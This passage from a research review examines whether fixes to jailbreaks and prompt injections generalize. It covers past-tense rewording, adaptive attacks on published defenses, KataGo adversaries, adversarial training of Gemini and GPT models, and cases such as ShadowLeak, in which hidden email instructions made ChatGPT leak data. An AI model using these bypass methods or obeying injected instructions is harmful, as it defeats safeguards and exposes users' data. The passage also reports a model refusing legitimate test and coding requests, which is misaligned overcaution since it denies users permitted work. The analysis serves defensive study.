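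Kirch and colleagues used the probes to alter a model's activations. Pushing the activations toward what a probe associated with successful attacks nearly doubled the attack success rate, and pushing them the other way reduced it about as much as safety training did. So the features the probes found affected the model's behavior and were not just coincidences, even though they differed between attacks.

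This finding can be consistent with AttentionSwitch, where training on plain requests protected against eight other families, because the two experiments test different things. A probe in Kirch's study has to predict whether an attack will work, which depends on how that attack interferes with refusal. A defense only has to detect that the request is harmful. Two jailbreaks could suppress refusal in quite different ways while the model still represented what the user was asking for in both cases.

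If so, fixes aimed at signs of a particular attack should transfer poorly, and fixes aimed at the harmful request itself should transfer better. The experiments are consistent with this, but none tested it directly. Some researchers are working on defenses that use no known attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* attributes the failures of earlier methods that adjust a model's activations to their fixed sets of training attacks, and proposes simulating the activations of a jailbroken model instead.

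### The past tense

An older experiment showed that a small change in wording could get past a model's refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. When given up to 20 past-tense versions of each, it complied with at least one version for 88% of the requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from zero to 53%.

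The study also includes a small example of a newer model resisting an old attack but not a new one. The researchers tried an earlier attack, which appends an automatically optimized string of text to the request, on two OpenAI models. Under a stricter judge of success, it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Under the same judge, rewriting requests in the past tense worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. This doesn't show that fixing the old weakness made GPT-4o more vulnerable to the new attack, since the models differed in many ways.

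As a fix, Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixing these with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured how often it refused harmless requests on the same sensitive topics.

| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Wrong refusals |
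|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The fix easily covered new requests in the same form, but the last part of the improvement, from a 24% attack success rate to zero, raised wrong refusals from 6% to 22%. With only 50 test requests, the true success rate could still be several percent. The researchers expected more data to improve the trade-off.

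These models are now obsolete, and developers train new ones on attacks written by other AI models, which can supply far more variety than a few hundred past-tense questions. Classifiers also screen answers as well as requests, so the answer to a harmless-looking question can still be blocked. Input filters alone had the same weakness as the models. In 2024, the input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked about 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

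The headline rates also overstate how much help an attacker would have got. A request counted as broken if any of 20 attempts worked, and many of the "successful" answers from the o1 models were too general to be of much use. The study is out of date as a measure of present risk, but it remains a clear example of mismatched generalization.

### What held-out attacks can show

If a defense fails in these experiments, against attacks that nobody designed to beat it, it will do no better against an attacker who targets it. R2D's 29% on the newer attacks is a reason to expect it to do at least as badly against such an attacker.

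A good result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on which attacks the researchers held out. Peng's and Pu's test attacks both count as "unseen", but Peng's were deliberate modifications of strategies the defender had seen, whereas Pu's newer attacks came from separate research groups. Pu's test therefore requires broader generalization. An attack with a new name may still rely on an old idea, and a benchmark with many such attacks will make a defense look more general than it is.

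Another limitation is that nearly all the models in the main experiments, apart from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and several were years old when tested. Small models are cheap to retrain and open to inspection, which makes controlled comparisons possible. But developers protect their largest models with several layers of safeguards, and more capable models can understand disguised requests that smaller ones can't. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well fixes protect the largest models. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra at least agree with the small-model results, since new techniques got further than old jailbreaks and their variations.

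The largest gap in these experiments is that the held-out attacks aren't adapted to the defense. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who know how a rapid response system works might design attacks around it. Obidov and colleagues' tests of AttentionSwitch give an idea of how much this could matter. The version trained on plain requests failed to reject about 5% of ready-made prompts from PAIR and one of the automated searches, but about 15% when the same two methods could adjust their prompts to the defended model.

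## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the fix

The two methods that tripled AttentionSwitch's failure rate adjusted their prompts by trial and error. An attacker who knows how a defense works can do more, such as choosing a method that suits it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of that defense. A fix changes the defense, so a jailbreak found before the fix cannot be an adaptive test of it.

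Researchers learned this from image classifiers, programs that recognize what a picture shows. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier misidentify it, and new attacks kept breaking published defenses. By 2020 adaptive testing was the accepted standard, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke thirteen defenses from leading conferences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that an attacker must tailor each attack to the defense and cannot automate the work. Later experiments on language models have partly overturned that view.

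Most of those experiments concern prompt injection. A jailbreak comes from the user, whereas a prompt injection typically comes from an outsider who hides instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or web page, to make the model act against that user. Both exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore, but a defense against one may not help much against the other, so these results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

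### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of these defenses had kept attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

| Kind of defense | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
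|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate | 2 | 95% for one; every attempt got past the other |

Of these defenses, training on known attacks is the most like an ordinary jailbreak fix. One model trained this way, MetaSecAlign, had let through 2% of a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Image classifiers gained meaningful protection only from training that kept generating new attacks against them, and only against those kinds of attack.

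The researchers put a lot of effort into these attacks. For one method, they trained an attacking model by giving it 32 sessions of five attempts at each target. They also held an online contest with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. On a subset where the two could be compared, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants 100%. The 100% figure counts a success by any contestant, so it does not mean a typical person could succeed.

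The automated search succeeded against MELON, one of the defenses with a hidden check, 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the details of the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker did. Keeping those details secret would have given little protection against a persistent attacker.

The study doesn't show how much harder the defenses made an attack, and Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure that. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they argue that a defense isn't truly secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for judging a claim of robustness, but a defense that lengthened an attack from a minute to a day would still stop many people.

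### A Go program with a known weakness

The cleanest public test of fixing one weakness and then looking for the next comes from the board game Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. KataGo plays far better than any human, but earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat a 2022 version in 97% of games. The attacker plays so badly that amateurs can beat it. It wins by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it then captures because KataGo fails to notice the danger. Human players can easily learn to avoid this trap.

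KataGo looks ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. It is already superhuman at 64 visits. More search usually makes it harder to trick, so an attacker's win rate means little without the number of visits.

The first defense was to train KataGo on the known losing pattern. In December 2022, its developer began using positions with such rings to start a small share of its practice games, and KataGo soon defended well against the original attacker. After KataGo had trained this way for a year, Tseng and colleagues trained two new attackers against it. One used a variation on the ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. The other won 91% at 512 visits with an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

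The developer then added positions from both attackers to the training, and the attackers' win rates fell to 3% and 0% against the May 2024 version. Tseng and colleagues built another attacker from earlier ones and trained it against that version. Using yet another ring, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The extra training took 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor). Including the earlier attackers' training, the total was 9% of the computing that had gone into KataGo.

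This last attacker also beat older versions of KataGo, so the latest fix had not created the weakness. The attackers had switched to a variant that already worked before that fix.

For the second defense, the researchers put KataGo through nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The final version lost less than 5% of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker then won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

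Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, so finding a new weakness took about 18 times as much compute as fixing a known one. The defense gave some protection. Two separately trained attackers won 81% and 91% of games against it at 512 visits, but only about 5% at 4,096. The original attacker had beaten the original KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. But the defended program had become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo. The fix therefore harmed normal use, as false positives do in a chatbot.

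The third defense was a different type of neural network. KataGo's network processed the board in small neighborhoods, which might have explained why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead, without any practice against the attack. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against the new program, but after further training the attacker won 78%.

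The table gives win rates at 4,096 and 65,536 visits for the new attackers, and mostly at fewer visits for earlier attackers. Each new attacker's figure in the last column includes the figures for any earlier attackers it was built from.

| Defense | Earlier attackers' win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on known losing positions | 0% to 3% | 75% and 56% | 9% |
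| Nine rounds of attack and defense | under 5% | 59% and 42% | 26% |
| A different type of network | 2.5% | 78% (65,536 visits only) | 467% |

The 467% is so high because the new program had received little training and the original attacker had received a lot. Adapting the attacker to the new program took about 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the program.

These results are discouraging for jailbreak fixes because Go should be an easy case. A player can make only a limited number of moves, and the weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner. Yet KataGo learned to avoid particular rings without learning to avoid rings in general. But the attackers could play any number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and could consult its network while choosing their moves, which is more access than any AI company gives attackers. Tseng and colleagues also suggest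 that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, since each one takes little effort to fix. That would depend on how many variants there are and on finding them with less effort.

### Training Gemini on attacks against its predecessor

Google tried a similar fix on Gemini, a commercial language model. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether text planted in an email or calendar event could make Gemini send a user's private information to an attacker. They generated attacks that worked on existing models and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the planted instructions and continue the user's task. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

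The fix appeared to generalize well against old attacks. The researchers tested both models on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all involving tools absent from Gemini 2.5's training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then used three automated methods to develop new attacks against each model.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
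|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (repeated rewriting by an AI model) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic (rewriting guided by a second model) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (adding strings of random text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Training nearly eliminated attacks that used random text but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. With the calendar tool, which the training had left out, the best of these ordinary-language attacks still worked almost every time. It also took no more work to find. TAP needed 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 to Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

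The 18% and the 94.6% measure different things, which explains part of the gap. The 18% is the share of a large set of old attacks that still worked, while the 94.6% is the success rate of the best new attack across many conversations. Attackers can discard attacks that fail, so the 94.6% is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than its predecessor, and the researchers had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

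Even the calendar test was a limited test of new attacks, because the researchers used the same three methods to prepare the training data. They say training may protect against methods nobody has thought of yet, but call the amount of protection "unquantifiable".

As a second layer of defense, Shi and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that told the model not to reveal private information. TAP's success rate with the calendar tool fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the warning alone, on Gemini 2.0, the rate was 10.8%. But a user may want the model to share private information with someone, and the researchers suspect that the warning would work less well against more complicated attacks.

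### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

If a model learns too little from a fixed set of attacks, a developer can train the attacker too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this for an AI agent that operates a web browser. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effort, in which OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models while training those models to resist it. The training used about as much computing as the final training stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

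Displacement appeared in an early experiment with this method. The attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy, dropped as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow set of attacks, so they used many defenders with different weaknesses. Models trained against a learning attacker did better on held-out tests than models trained against one that stayed the same.

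The researchers tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack absent from its training:

- **Stronger attacks.** They sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half.
- **New tasks.** They held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving AI agents that write software.
- **Human attacks.** They reran attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest.
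- **New attacks by GPT-Red.** They let GPT-Red query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, in scenarios from the same contest.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of the first two groups, and up to 89% in some. It resisted all the human-written attacks, though these were written for older models. In the last test, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded, a much better result than Google's. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

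The 4% is a success rate per attempt, so an attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of eventually succeeding. More importantly, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had only trained against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adapt its prompts to the new model, but its own training had stopped. This is like testing the defended KataGo from the Go experiment against an attacker it had already practiced against, and KataGo did best under that condition. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against GPT-5.6, preferably one built by somebody else.

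The results are also limited evidence about jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red less on getting past refusals than on prompt injection, and they list jailbreaks, images and attacks over several turns as areas for more work. But one result suggests that a fix can cover a whole class of attack. An early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of prompt injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. OpenAI reports that attacks of this kind now succeed less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

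### What adaptation costs an attacker

An adaptive attacker uses the defense's responses to drop attacks that fail and keep improving those that come closest to working. An adaptive test is therefore a search for the defense's weakest point, while a held-out test averages over strong and weak points.

Adaptive tests can still make a defense look stronger than it is if the attack is poor. When Shi and colleagues tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0 against three attack methods, the adapted attacks did at least as well as the unadapted ones in 16 of the 24 combinations, but worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defenses remained vulnerable but gave the automated methods misleading feedback. A careful tester therefore tries the old attacks as well as the adapted ones.

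The usual objection to these experiments is that most real attackers won't adapt, because adapting takes skill, time and many queries. Someone who only copies jailbreaks from the internet may give up when they stop working. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying that detectors can stop some "unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". But none of these studies measured how many real attackers adapt, so we can't tell from them which column of the earlier invented example, about 9% or about 59%, is closer to the truth.

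Monitoring may be a stronger reason for optimism. Google's tests deliberately left out monitoring and limits on how fast an attacker can send queries. If monitoring had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting each query, an attacker who needed 2,160 queries, as TAP did with the calendar tool, would have about a 12% chance (0.999²¹⁶⁰) of finishing undetected. A developer that bans detected accounts could stop most such attacks, even if the final prompt would have worked.

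Attackers can reduce that risk by spreading their queries over many accounts or by practicing elsewhere. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. Practicing on a different model is less reliable, as the drop from 92% to 18% between Gemini versions shows.

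The money and skill involved may not deter many people. Shi and colleagues estimated that developing a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash costs under $10. AI models can also supply much of the skill. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but even GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did considerably better when it could query the target. Developers have more control over how many queries an attacker can make, at least on models they run themselves.

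## What happened after particular jailbreaks were fixed

Developers sometimes publish accounts of jailbreaks they have fixed in commercial models. These accounts cover complete systems, including the monitoring and account bans that most experiments leave out. But the cases were not designed as experiments, and the developer usually decides what to measure and publish. To judge a fix from such an account, readers need to know what was reported, what the developer changed, how the system was retested, and what happened next.

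### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the weeks before, its staff, the US government, several private organizations and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI models) had attacked the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

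On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

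The administration feared that hostile actors would jailbreak Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) summarizes a Wired report that White House officials wanted Anthropic to block every jailbreak before releasing Fable again. Security experts called this impossible. Anthropic had already argued on the day of the order that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases.

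Anthropic considered the bypass minor and thought the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work. It found that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but at least one outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, discusses the report in an Atlantic article quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic had shown her the report but, she said, was not paying her. She described IT experts asking Fable to help find and fix bugs, and thought the model was "working as intended".

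The comparison with other models shows only that the flaws in the report were easy to find. An attacker might use the same technique on a harder target, where only a model as capable as Fable would succeed. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its public account doesn't describe any tests on harder targets.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier on the behavior in the report. It blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so someone who repeated the Amazon experiment after the fix might have lost very little. The fix helps only if the technique could also have unlocked something that Opus 4.8 cannot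 do.

The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This problem is hard to avoid when a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing. During the suspension, Willison posted a passage arguing that nobody could remove the reported ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even before the fix, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later reported fewer false positives in Fable 5.1, which suggests that at least part of the problem was temporary.

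Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the fix added, because the old version received the same praise.

The 99% figure doesn't show this either, because it covers only the reported technique. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording, and it gives no result for variants. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day, and that the suspension cut the testing short. If attackers had chosen evenly among these 11 and the Amazon technique, and all 12 worked equally well, blocking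 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique would have cut successful attacks by about 8%, and hardly at all once attackers had switched to the others. This calculation understates the fix's benefit if the other 11 unlocked less than the Amazon technique did, which a count of jailbreaks doesn't show.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic also opened a program for outside researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks. There seems to be no public report of a variant of the Amazon technique getting past the new classifier, but this is weak evidence that no such variant exists, since researchers who find one may report it privately. The closest public claim is in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news story from December 5. In it, a researcher who in July had described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots says that one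 still works and that the company doesn't answer emails about it. This is one person's claim, and nothing links the jailbreak to the Amazon technique. If the claim is true, Anthropic has left a known jailbreak unfixed for months, which is a different failure from a fix that doesn't generalize.

### GPT-5.5

In the Fable 5 case, a government acted on a narrow jailbreak. Two months earlier, AISI had found a much broader one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It produced prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in long agentic tasks.

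OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, which it doesn't describe. AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes the same account to the institute. The updates may have worked, but without that check it is unclear whether AISI would have needed more than the original six hours to find another universal jailbreak.

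Outside teams tested OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the severe jailbreaks it had verified from those tests. In biology, persistent experts got harmful answers from the model itself, but a classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks, and the complete system blocked the verified ones. These results show that OpenAI reran known attacks and that one layer of defense could stop attacks that another missed, but not how well the final version would have resisted new attempts by the same experts.

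### GPT-5.6

OpenAI did run such a test for GPT-5.6, which followed in the summer. The company says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests it again. The system card gives success rates for one attack, which OpenAI found itself. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, the benchmark of security tasks.

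| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking turned off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, with the safeguards as they were in early testing | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further mitigations | 0% |

The jailbreak was dangerous because it hardly affected the model's ability, as the first two rows show. A prompt contorted enough to get past safeguards could easily have made the answers worse. The existing safeguards had already stopped most of the attack, and the fix stopped the rest.

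The 0% has the same limitation as Anthropic's 99%, because OpenAI measured it on the attack that had prompted the fix. That attack was the best from a very large search, but the search had run against the earlier safeguards. The natural next step would be to repeat the search on the improved system and report the best new result. OpenAI says it will keep searching automatically while the model is in use, but the card gives no success rate for a new attack.

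Human testers attacked the improved system. Four private organizations had access for more than a month from June 3, and OpenAI revised its safeguards as they reported problems. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before the launch. AISI worked in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and testing again after OpenAI responded. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

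These rounds are the closest public equivalent to the adaptive experiments on KataGo, and they had much the same results. AISI's experience looks more like the hypothetical system described earlier with 200 weaknesses, where fixing four made little difference, than the one with five.

This result could still be less discouraging than it looks. OpenAI doesn't give the hours for each round, and an increase from two hours to eight would also fit the phrase "within hours". As it worked, AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts, none of which a real attacker would see. The card also doesn't explain how the jailbreaks from different rounds were related. If the later ones were variants of the earlier ones, OpenAI's fixes were too narrow, but if they relied on other weaknesses, each fix may have worked and there were many more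 weaknesses to find.

OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this causes friction for legitimate users. OpenAI lets these users retry a blocked request on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

### The joint tests of 2025

In September 2025, both companies published accounts of AISI and CAISI's tests of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is especially useful because it describes narrower and broader fixes to the same classifiers, which protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

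Some of the fixes were narrow. The testers found that certain false annotations in a text could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic fixed that flaw. They also found universal jailbreaks that broke harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, and Anthropic made targeted improvements to its filters. Another fix was much broader. After the testers built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognize them, Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness instead of training a classifier to spot that encoding.

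This is the kind of fix that the theory favors, but Anthropic gives no success rates from before and after the change. It also doesn't say whether the testers tried other attacks of the same class, or whether the redesign came before or after they found the jailbreaks that split up harmful text. The case therefore shows that a developer can respond to one jailbreak with a broad fix, but not how much more protection the broad fix gave.

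The testers also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. This complicates the argument over Fable 5, because a jailbreak that unlocks little today may still be a good starting point for a better one. A developer therefore has a reason to fix it even if it does no harm as reported. But a fix that stops only the weak version may do nothing against stronger attacks developed from it.

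OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two ordinary software flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

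That speed says little about jailbreak fixes, because part of the attack relied on flaws in conventional code.

AISI's work on OpenAI's biology safeguards is better evidence. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the results. In a separate exercise, 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts to attack ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat.

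OpenAI reports that by the end of the tests, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques, and it triggered many warnings while developing them. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests. Otherwise, an attacker who triggered that many warnings would probably have been banned before finishing a jailbreak.

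This is the most encouraging of the cases, and it fits the earlier point that monitoring may matter more than preventing every jailbreak. It also contrasts with AISI's experience of GPT-5.6 a year later. One possible reason is that programmers ask for help with software flaws every day, so cybersecurity safeguards have to allow many requests that resemble attacks, whereas a developer can block a good deal of advanced biology without most users noticing. Another is that the two accounts measure different things. OpenAI reports how many warnings AISI triggered in biology and how quickly AISI worked in cybersecurity, but it doesn't report both measures for either subject. A jailbreak that takes a few hours could still trigger enough warnings to get a real attacker banned.

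The governments' own notices don't give the missing numbers. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, says the tests led to concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' accounts of them.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

The clearest published example of a variant getting past a fix involves prompt injection rather than a jailbreak. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT users who had connected it to their email and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sent an email with instructions hidden from the recipient. When the recipient asked ChatGPT to summarize the inbox, it could follow those instructions and send private information to the attacker. Even a simple version worked about half the time. The user did not have to click anything, and because the data left from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer had almost no way to notice the leak.

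Radware, a security company, reported the problem to OpenAI on June 18, 2025. OpenAI told the company on September 3 that it had fixed the problem, and Radware published its findings two weeks later.

In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced a second attack, ZombieAgent. Radware's researchers had used what they learned from ShadowLeak to find a flaw in OpenAI's guardrails against prompt injection. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that ChatGPT now had a rule restricting how it could send data out, and that ZombieAgent got data out without breaking the rule. The new attack could also do more damage than ShadowLeak, because it could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that took effect every time the victim used ChatGPT, and it could spread to the victim's contacts. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent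 Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

The rule addressed how the data left ChatGPT, but the model could still treat text in an email as instructions from its user. An attacker who could exploit that weakness only needed another way to get the data out.

How far this applies to jailbreaks is uncertain. A prompt injection harms the user, so a developer can protect the user by limiting what the agent may do, for example by requiring approval before it sends anything. Such limits can work even when the injection fools the model. They help much less against a jailbreak, where the user wants the harmful answer and the answer itself does the damage. Developers therefore have more ways to fix a prompt injection, including narrow fixes that leave the model's behavior unchanged. ZombieAgent got around a fix of that kind, but a classifier that judges whether an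 answer is harmful could fail in other ways.

The case is also weak evidence on whether publishing a weakness helps other attackers, because Radware found both attacks and already knew the details of ShadowLeak when OpenAI fixed it. The fix may have helped Radware's researchers, since they could see what ChatGPT now refused to do and look for a way around it. But they also knew where to look, and an attacker who had only read the published description might have taken much longer.

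### What case reports can show

ZombieAgent shows that a variant can get past a fix, but not how often this happens, because nobody publishes a count of the fixes after which no variant appeared. Companies tend to publish the striking cases. A security company attracts customers by breaking a famous product again, and a developer reassures its customers by announcing a successful fix. Neither has much reason to write about a fix that worked without incident, and a developer has even less reason to write about one that failed before anyone outside the company noticed.

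Different parties can also give very different accounts of the same model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that people had bypassed the model's restrictions on cyberattacks almost at once. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed one public claim of a jailbreak from that month. The company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the researcher's examples and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. It added that the researcher had gotten the model to stop refusing but had not defeated the separate classifiers. Both sides could be partly right, because getting a model to stop refusing is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense even if the classifiers would still block anything dangerous. An outsider would need the full transcripts to judge, and developers have good reasons not to publish them.

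Most results after a fix come from repeating the attack that the developer had just fixed, including the two precise figures, 99% for Fable 5 and 0% for GPT-5.6. The exceptions are AISI's repeated rounds with OpenAI, in which the testers looked for something new each time, but these are public mainly through OpenAI's own summaries. None of the accounts includes how many hours the same testers, with the same access, needed to break the system before and after a fix.

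## Repeated measurements of how hard models are to break

The best test of whether years of fixes have made attacks harder would be to have the same testers attack one model after another and record the effort each time. The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to doing this. It has evaluated AI models since November 2023 and measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

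### Expert hours

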